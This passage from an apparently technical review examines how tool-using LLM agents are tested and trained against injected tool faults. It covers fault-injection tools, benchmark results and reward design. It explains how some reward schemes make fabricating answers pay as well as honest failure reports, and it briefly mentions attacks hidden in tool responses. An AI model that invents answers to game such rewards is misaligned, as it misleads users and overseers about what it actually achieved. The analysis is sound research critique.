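Gupta tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. There were 1,280 episodes in all, and code checked the final state. Each model ran in two agent designs: ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion, which also reviews its own failures. Under the medium profile, ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. A separate experiment injected one type of fault at a time:

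| Faults injected | Episodes passed |
|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 98.75% |
| Partial responses only | 97.5% |
| Mixed | 96.25% |
| Rate limits only | 93.75% |

Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage. But each row covers only 80 episodes, so the gap between mixed faults and rate limits is two episodes, and the gap between the best and worst rows is four. The high score for timeouts is also weak evidence about double bookings, since the tool never runs before one of these timeouts.

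The second study tried to base its mix of faults on evidence. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) collected 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes from 1,774 public projects that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. A language model sorted the reported failures by type and persistence. The study's program, MCP-Injector, sits between the agent and the tool server and injects faults in the same proportions as the reported failures. It can return an error, delay a response, never respond, or alter the result in several ways.

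The experiments tested two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks on 25 tasks, with three runs for each combination. A language model scored the results. Average task completion fell from 8.08 out of 10 without faults to 3.23 with them. Most runs still finished (91.1% for the larger model and 95.6% for the smaller one), so the agents usually produced an answer, but its quality was much lower. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, although the margin of error was wide.

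The fall in the score is hard to interpret because 91% of the fault profile is permanent. When a necessary tool never works again, even a perfect agent may be unable to finish, so the score partly measures how much each task depends on its tools. The score fell by 97% on a task that used live data about games, but by only 19% on unit conversions, which a model can do from memory. In one unit-conversion run, an agent hardly used the tools, worked out every conversion itself and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task.

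Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that fired in Iannillo and colleagues' study were transient or intermittent, so the study can't show whether these agents retry well. MCP-Injector doesn't simulate truncated data or changed schemas. One framework received an average of 8.6 faults per run and the others about two, and Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to separate exposure to faults from skill at handling them.

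### Two ways to inject faults

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a tool that lets developers reproduce a single fault. The tool runs the agent against its real tools and records every response, then runs the agent again using the recorded responses with one of them changed. Any call that isn't in the recording goes to the real tool. The developer can then add a remedy, such as automatic retries, and run the agent a third time with the same fault to see whether the remedy helps.

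AgentCheck comes with 120 scenarios, ten for each of twelve types of fault. They cover execution failures such as timeouts and denied permissions, faulty data, and attacks hidden in tool responses. Five agents each passed between 77 and 105 scenarios. All of them did worst on faulty data, where the best agent passed only 29 of 40 scenarios.

The tests of automatic retries show why a simulated fault should persist across retries when the real one would. With Llama 3.3 70B, retries raised the number of timeout scenarios passed from 3 to 10 out of 10, while the number for stale data fell from 4 to 3. Retries also raised the number for denied permissions from 3 to 10, but AgentCheck changes only one response, so the retry got the normal answer where a real API would have returned the 403 again.

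Google's agent framework, ADK, has a simpler feature, still experimental, that intercepts calls to chosen tools. ADK's *Environment simulation for evaluations* describes the settings. To make 5% of refund calls fail with a 503, a developer would write:

```python
ToolSimulationConfig(
    tool_name="refund_order",
    injection_configs=[InjectionConfig(
        injection_probability=0.05,
        random_seed=7,
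        injected_error=InjectedError(
            injected_http_error_code=503,
            error_message="Service unavailable",
        ),
    )],
)
```

The developer can also add a delay or restrict the fault to calls with certain arguments, such as order A17. This is enough to test whether an agent reads an error message. But the injected error replaces the real call, so the refund never goes through. The documented settings also include no outages or failures that clear after two attempts. The developer needs a wrapper like the one above to model those cases.

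### How often real services fail

There is very little published data on how often agents' tools fail in normal use. Most developers of test environments simply choose a rate:

| Environment | Calls that fail | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| ClawEnvKit | 25% | Chosen by its developers |
| Gupta | 7.5%, 17.5% or 27.5% | Chosen for light, medium and heavy stress |
| *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) | About 12% or 43%, if faults don't overlap | Chosen for mild and harsh profiles |

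*ANI-Gamut* deliberately sets its fault rate above realistic levels. That is reasonable for training too, because at a rate of 0.1% only about 1 in 80 twelve-call rollouts would contain a fault. But an agent that meets a fault on every fourth call may learn to double-check everything.

Iannillo and colleagues have the best evidence on types of fault, but they counted problem reports rather than failed calls. People rarely report a timeout that went away on the second try, so the 0.75% share of transient faults in the profile is almost certainly far below the share in everyday use. Iannillo and colleagues recognise this bias and call their profile a stress test.

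For refunds, the most important number is the share of timed-out calls that went through anyway, because it determines how often retrying without checking refunds the customer twice. None of these studies measures it on real services. A shop could estimate it by checking each timed-out refund in its own records against the payment company's ledger a day later.

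## Training agents with injected faults

A mock API that times out and enforces rate limits gives an agent errors to practise on, but the practice may not help or be worth the effort. The agent might learn to recover from errors or to repeat every call until something works.

The case for practising with faults comes from robotics. A robot trained in simulation often performs poorly in the real world because the simulated floor had the wrong friction or the camera images were too clean. Domain randomisation addresses this by varying conditions such as textures, masses, friction and sensor noise during training. The range is wide enough that real conditions probably fall within it, so no single setting has to be accurate. Some versions widen the range as the robot improves.

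This method suits tool-using agents because developers rarely know how often real services fail. For the refund tool, a developer would vary the timeout rate, outage length and error wording instead of guessing the payment company's exact figures. But the method covers only the conditions the developer thinks to vary.

### What random failures cost a travel planner

Wu and colleagues injected failures while training a 3-billion-parameter version of their trip planner, which searches a local database with six lookup tools. Any call could return a message that the tool "is not available" instead of a result. They varied the failure rate from 0% to 10% and kept everything else the same, including the reward for meeting whole groups of constraints.

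At rates up to 5%, the agent's final success rate barely changed. At 10%, training was slower and more erratic, and the agent did clearly worse on every measure.

Planning a trip takes many calls, so even a low failure rate per call affects many rollouts. The demonstrations that the model learned from before reinforcement learning averaged 9.2 calls each. With nine calls, a 5% rate affects 37% of rollouts at least once, and a 10% rate affects 61%. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that fewer rollouts succeed, so the agent gets fewer rewards to learn from. Luck may also have distorted the rewards, if the eight attempts at a task didn't share the same failures.

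The experiment measured the harm from failures but not the benefit. All the agents took the final test with tools that always worked, so an agent that had learned to recover could not show it. Agents could also learn little from the message except to disregard its wording. It suggests that the tool is gone, but each failure was random, so an immediate retry worked at least nine times out of ten.

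### Better recovery without practice on failing tools

Zhou and colleagues left failing tools out of training to see whether other kinds of difficulty would prepare an agent for them. Their benchmark, AgentRobustBench, consists of 199 short tasks from five existing benchmarks, altered in 22 ways.

| What changes | Example | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text that the agent reads | A misspelt request | Under 5 points |
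| The list of tools | A second tool with the same name | 10 to 20 points |
| Information for choosing a tool | A wrong tool with "Budget" in its name and a higher listed cost | About 40 points |
| The first tool response | A timeout or a 429 | About 30 points |

For the last group, the test program intercepts the agent's first call and returns one of six errors. The agent then gets another turn and scores only if it makes the correct call.

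The training method, ToolRL-DR, starts from ToolRL, a published recipe that uses GRPO to teach a model to write correct tool calls. Zhou and colleagues replaced nearly all of ToolRL's 4,000 clean training examples with altered ones from the first three groups. They kept the code, settings and 3-billion-parameter starting model the same.

Accuracy on unaltered tasks was almost identical after the two kinds of training (63.8% with clean examples and 64.3% with altered ones). But the loss from runtime errors fell from 31.5 points to 23.1, which is the 27% improvement mentioned earlier. The six errors and 199 tasks make 1,194 trials, and the published percentages give these counts:

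| Response after a runtime error | Trained on clean examples | Trained on altered examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 386 | 492 |
| Wrong call | 428 | 462 |
| No call | 380 | 240 |

When the agent made no call, it often wrote that the tool seemed to have failed and suggested trying again later. Such omissions fell from 47.0% of failures to 34.2%, while wrong calls rose from 53.0% to 65.8%. Failures still fell overall, because there were 140 fewer omissions and only 34 more wrong calls.

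Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to a more persistent retry policy. The counts mostly support this. The agent's calls were also slightly more accurate (52% correct, up from 47%), but the additional calls would have produced more than 60% of the gain even if accuracy had stayed the same.

The scoring gives credit only for a correct retry, even after a 401 or 403 error, when a real service would normally refuse the same call again. An agent that told the user it lacked permission would score zero. Training may therefore have taught agents to retry in some cases where not retrying was sensible.

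The 27% figure also depends on the comparison. The same results include the models before any ToolRL training, which shows what training on clean examples did to them:

| Accuracy before and after training on clean examples | Working tools | After a runtime error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.3% → 70.4% | 36.8% → 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.8% → 63.8% | 37.1% → 32.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.8% → 62.8% | 34.4% → 33.2% |

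Clean training made all three models better when tools worked and slightly worse when tools failed. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on altered examples reached 41.2% after an error, but more than half of its advantage over the clean-trained version came from the decline that clean training had caused.

Imitation training did far more damage. The same Qwen model, trained to copy clean examples without reinforcement learning, scored 59.8% with working tools and 2.1% after an error. This is the most direct evidence so far that training without failures can harm recovery, but it doesn't prove that the missing errors were the cause. The training examples were fixed texts rather than live exchanges with a tool, so the model may have lost the ability to respond to tool output of any kind.

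Other models in the comparison don't follow the pattern. The MUA-RL models, which trained in longer conversations with simulated users, handled runtime errors better than their untrained counterparts at 8 and 32 billion parameters but worse at 14 billion.

A further test suggests that training on a fault directly would help more than this indirect training. Accuracy on tasks with misleading tool information was 18.8% after clean training, 23.0% after training on the other two kinds of alteration, and 30.3% when the training also included misleading tool information. Nobody ran the equivalent test with runtime errors.

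### Episodes that call for a retry, a switch or a stop

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, trained an agent on failing tools directly. (They are not the team behind *Try, Check and Retry*.) They argue that purely random faults confuse skill with luck. If a fault happens to clear, an agent that retries everything looks robust, and if it happens to persist, a sensible agent may fail anyway. They therefore decide in advance what each episode will require:

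- **Retry.** No tool is permanently out of action, so trying again can work.
- **Switch.** One of several equivalent tools fails for the whole episode, and the agent has to use another.
- **Stop.** Every route to the answer fails for the whole episode, and the agent should hand the customer to a human.

The environment then handles each call like this, in simplified form:

```python
def respond(call):
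    if call.tool in blocked:                 # set before the episode starts
        return blocked_message(call)         # the tool never runs
    fault = None
    if faults_so_far < 5 and failures_in_a_row[call.tool] < 2:
        fault = draw_fault(call.tool)        # no fault 60% of the time
    if fault in EXPLICIT:
        return error_message(fault)          # the tool never runs
    reply = run(call)
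    if fault in SILENT:
        reply = corrupt(reply, fault)
    return reply
```

In a retry episode, `blocked` is empty. In a switch episode, it holds one tool, and in a stop episode, it holds every tool that could lead to a solution. Blocked calls don't count towards the limit of five random faults.

While random faults are still allowed, 26% of calls to working tools return one of six explicit errors: a timeout, rate limit, server error, authorization error, malformed response or changed schema. Another 14% run normally but return missing, out-of-date or slightly wrong data. To let agents switch tools in the retail tasks, the team added five lookup tools, such as one that finds a product by name instead of by ID.

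They first tested seven untrained models on ten sets of customer-service and function-calling tasks, without the added tools. Success fell by 1.8 to 46.7 points in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set. In the other, Qwen3-8B gained 6 points on a set of only 50 airline tasks. The smallest sets have a margin of error of about 5 to 7 points, so that gain and several of the smaller losses could be due to chance.

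Large models also scored lower with faults injected. Qwen3-235B fell from 57.9% to 42.1% on τ²-bench's retail tasks, and GLM-4.7 fell from 77.5% to 38.5% on function calling. Some decline is expected with so many faults, and the team calls the setting a severe stress test. But the small model they later trained fell from about 64% to 53% on retail tasks even when only 5% of calls had a fault.

### What training added and what a prompt added

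Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 937 retail tasks and tested it on 402 others. They used DAPO with 16 attempts per task, eight with working tools and eight with faults. Training began with retry episodes that had at most two faults each, then introduced switching, and finally added stop episodes, which rose from 10% of the mix to 25%.

The untrained model seldom recovered from a fault, so training had little good behaviour to reinforce. The team therefore added text called Bayesian Tool Memory to the model's prompt. It contains estimates of how often episodes succeed after a given tool returns a given error, a list of substitute tools, and rules such as retrying once before doing anything else. The text can also help an agent in use, whether or not it has been trained.

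| Qwen3-4B, held-out tasks solved | Working tools | Faults | Faults, with the five added tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Trained, no memory at test time | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Untrained, with memory | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Trained, with memory | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

Training produced some lasting improvement. Even without the memory, the trained agent solved 6.3 percentage points more of the tasks with faults, and it did no worse when the tools worked. But adding the memory to an untrained model gained 16.8 points, so a team that needs a more robust agent quickly would do better to start with the prompt.

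The memory's result somewhat overstates what a deployed agent would gain, because the estimates changed after each test episode according to whether the benchmark's grader had passed it, and a deployed agent has no such grader. On the full set of 1,339 tasks, which includes the training tasks, the untrained model solved 23.2% without the memory, 37.8% with fixed estimates and 41.6% with updated ones. Most of the fixed version's benefit came from the rules and the list of substitutes. With those but no learned estimates, the model solved 33.7%, compared with 24.9% with the estimates alone. This is convenient for a small shop, which can write rules by hand.

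It is less clear that the faults made the training work. The paper has no control run that uses the same training, including the memory, with tools that never fail. A plain GRPO run left the success rate under faults at 23.0% on the full set, but that run lacked the memory as well as the faults. The best indirect evidence that the faults helped is that success with working tools hardly changed, which suggests that the agent learned something about recovery and didn't just get better at retail tasks. Each trained model also comes from a single training run. The larger Qwen3-8B gained 4.1 points under faults and lost 1.5 points without them.

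The memory and the training helped with different faults. The memory was most useful for timeouts, rate limits, server errors and malformed responses, where it added 18 to 25 points and training then added only 1 to 7 more. Training added 10 to 12.5 points on top of the memory for authorization errors, changed schemas and plausible wrong values. The memory alone made the agent 4.6 points worse on wrong values, which is not too surprising, since a rule about what to do after an error doesn't help when the agent sees no error.

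One task shows how the behaviour changed. A customer wanted to change the address on an order, make an exchange in the same order, and cancel another order. The untrained model completed the first two requests, hit a schema error while looking up the second order, and immediately transferred the customer to a human. The trained model hit a rate limit near the start, retried the call, and completed all three requests. The two runs may have had different faults, so this is an illustration rather than a fair comparison.

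Recovering from faults takes more tokens. Under faults, the trained agent with memory used 67% more tokens than the untrained one, partly because the untrained one gave up early. It still used 19% more when the tools worked. Without a KL penalty, training collapsed within 25 to 30 iterations, with a repetition rate above 80%.

### Why stopping earns nothing

If the refund service is down all day, the agent should try again, look for another way to issue the refund, and then tell Ana that it hasn't gone through and pass her to a colleague. A grader that requires a refund in the database gives this behavior no credit.

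Chen and colleagues have the same problem. Their reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} \text{eff} \cdot \text{rep} & \text{if the agent completes the task} \\ 0.3 \cdot \dfrac{m}{n} \cdot \text{rep} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $m$ is the number of required actions that the agent performed, out of $n$. The factor "eff" starts at 1 and loses 0.02 for every turn after the twelfth, down to a minimum of 0.3. The factor "rep" falls from 1 to 0.5 when the agent makes the same call three times, and to 0 when it makes it four times.

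Only the second line can apply in a stop episode. An agent that hands Ana over promptly gets the same partial credit as one that tries tools at random until its turns run out, unless the second agent repeats itself. The reward discourages calling one tool over and over, but it gives no credit for recognising that the task is impossible.

A bonus for stopping looks like the natural fix, but the team left it out because it could teach the agent to give up early. A simple calculation supports their caution. Let $u$ be the share of tasks that are impossible and $c$ the agent's chance of completing a possible one, for a reward of 1. Any honest handover earns a bonus $b$. Suppose an agent that tries first always hands over on the impossible tasks, but earns nothing when it botches a possible one. The average rewards are

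$$\text{try first: } (1-u)\,c + u\,b, \qquad \text{stop at once: } b.$$

Stopping at once earns more reward whenever $b > c$, no matter how few tasks are impossible. The untrained Qwen3-4B solved about 20% of the tasks under faults, so with a bonus of 0.3 it would have earned more by handing over every customer immediately. The models that most need to practise recovery are therefore the most likely to learn to stop at once instead.

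Controlled episodes allow a better bonus, because the developer knows which tasks are impossible and can limit the bonus to those. Stopping at once then earns $ub$, while trying first earns $(1-u)c + ub$, which is always more. With a turn penalty, however, an agent that stops at once on an impossible task would score slightly higher than one that checks the alternatives first, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would magnify the difference. The developer could give the bonus only when the log shows that the agent tried every available route. None of these experiments tested this, though it seems worth testing.

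Chen and colleagues relied on the memory's rules and on exposure to stop episodes. After they added those episodes to training, the agent handed over 33.3% of episodes, up from 23.7%. This count doesn't separate justified handovers from premature ones, and the final test contained no impossible tasks. The team doesn't claim that the agent learned when to stop.

### Validation and faults in one simulator

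A training environment can enforce schemas and inject faults in the same place. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to search for tools and call several at once, in a simulator that covers 50,011 tool descriptions. The simulator has three parts:

1. A rule layer checks that the tool exists, that the required arguments are present and that they fit the schema. It also injects errors such as rate limits and network failures.
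2. A language model, trained on about 242,000 recorded requests and responses, answers valid calls.
3. A cache stores responses for reuse.

A hand-written mock could use the same kind of rule layer in front of its own code. The mock should validate each call before injecting faults, so that a malformed call always gets the same refusal and only valid calls get random faults. Otherwise an agent that sends "forty dollars" might get a timeout and conclude that it should resend the same call.

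The team set the injection rate at 5% when it generated 10,906 demonstrations for the agent to imitate before reinforcement learning. The demonstrations average about 3.5 tool calls each, so roughly one in six should contain an injected fault. This lets the agent see how to carry on after a failure before it has to learn this by trial and error.

The finished agent solved 59.9% of the tasks on ToolBench, a benchmark of public APIs, compared with 55.5% for the best system built on the much larger GPT-4.1. Yue and colleagues attribute the higher score to how their agent plans its calls. They never trained a version without the rule layer, so it is unclear whether validation or faults contributed.

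Their reward is harsher on honest failure than the one in *BENCH2ROBUST*. A language-model judge decides whether the answer is complete and faithful to the tool results, and whether those results contain enough evidence.

| Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Complete, faithful and supported by enough evidence | 1.5 |
| Faithful and based on enough evidence, but incomplete | 0.5 |
| Unfaithful, although the tools supplied enough evidence | 0 |
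| Honest report that the tools failed | −0.5 |
| Unfaithful answer without enough evidence | −0.5 |

When the tools supply nothing useful, an honest report and a fabricated answer earn the same −0.5. In practice fabrication may earn slightly more, because the judge can make mistakes. If it accepted one invented answer in 20 as complete and well supported, inventing answers would average −0.4. An honest report has almost no chance of a lucky verdict, since the judge's instructions explicitly forbid giving it credit for completion. (In a check of 100 rollouts, the judge agreed with human annotators about faithfulness 83% of the time.)

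The instructions justify this by stating that the tasks are meant to be completable. That is reasonable if faults are rare and disappear on a retry, because an agent that reports failure in those conditions has usually given up too soon. If a developer adds permanent faults to the simulator without changing the reward, training will push the agent towards making things up.

### Objections to training with faults

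The travel planner is the best evidence that faults slow learning, but its 10% threshold isn't a general limit. Chen and colleagues injected faults far more often, and their agent did just as well with working tools as before. Half of each task's attempts had no faults, faults in the other half were capped, and the hardest episodes came last. Any of these choices may have protected the agent. The models and tasks also differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the schedule of faults matters at least as much as their rate.

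An agent might also memorise artificial errors instead of learning to recover. Every timeout in *BENCH2ROBUST* comes with the same message saying that the request timed out after 30 seconds, and the test uses new tasks but the same nine types of fault as the training. Zhou and colleagues' agent improved on runtime errors that its training didn't include, which partly answers this concern. A better test would keep some types of fault and some wordings out of training and measure recovery on those. Varying the wording during training might also help an agent that will work with many services.

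The training gains come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and they shrink when the tasks change. The agent trained on retail tasks improved under faults by 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points on function calling, but its gain on telecom tasks was within the noise. It is unknown whether much larger models would benefit. Some clearly have room to improve, since Zhou and colleagues found that 32-billion-parameter models often lost as much accuracy to runtime errors as 8-billion-parameter models. But none of these experiments trained or tested the strongest current models, which may already do most of what this training teaches.

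The severe fault rates are a limited concern because the trained agent with memory still beat the untrained one by 9.0 points when faults affected 5% of calls, compared with 22.2 points at 40%. But both figures combine the effects of training and memory, and nobody measured the effect of training alone at the lower rate.

The faults omit a case that is more serious for the refund tool, in which a call takes effect but still returns an error. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, a call that returns an explicit error has never taken effect, so a retry is always safe, a simplification that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Their agent's memory includes a rule to retry a failed tool at least once before considering anything else. That is good advice in their environment, but with the shop's real payment service it would sometimes pay Ana twice.
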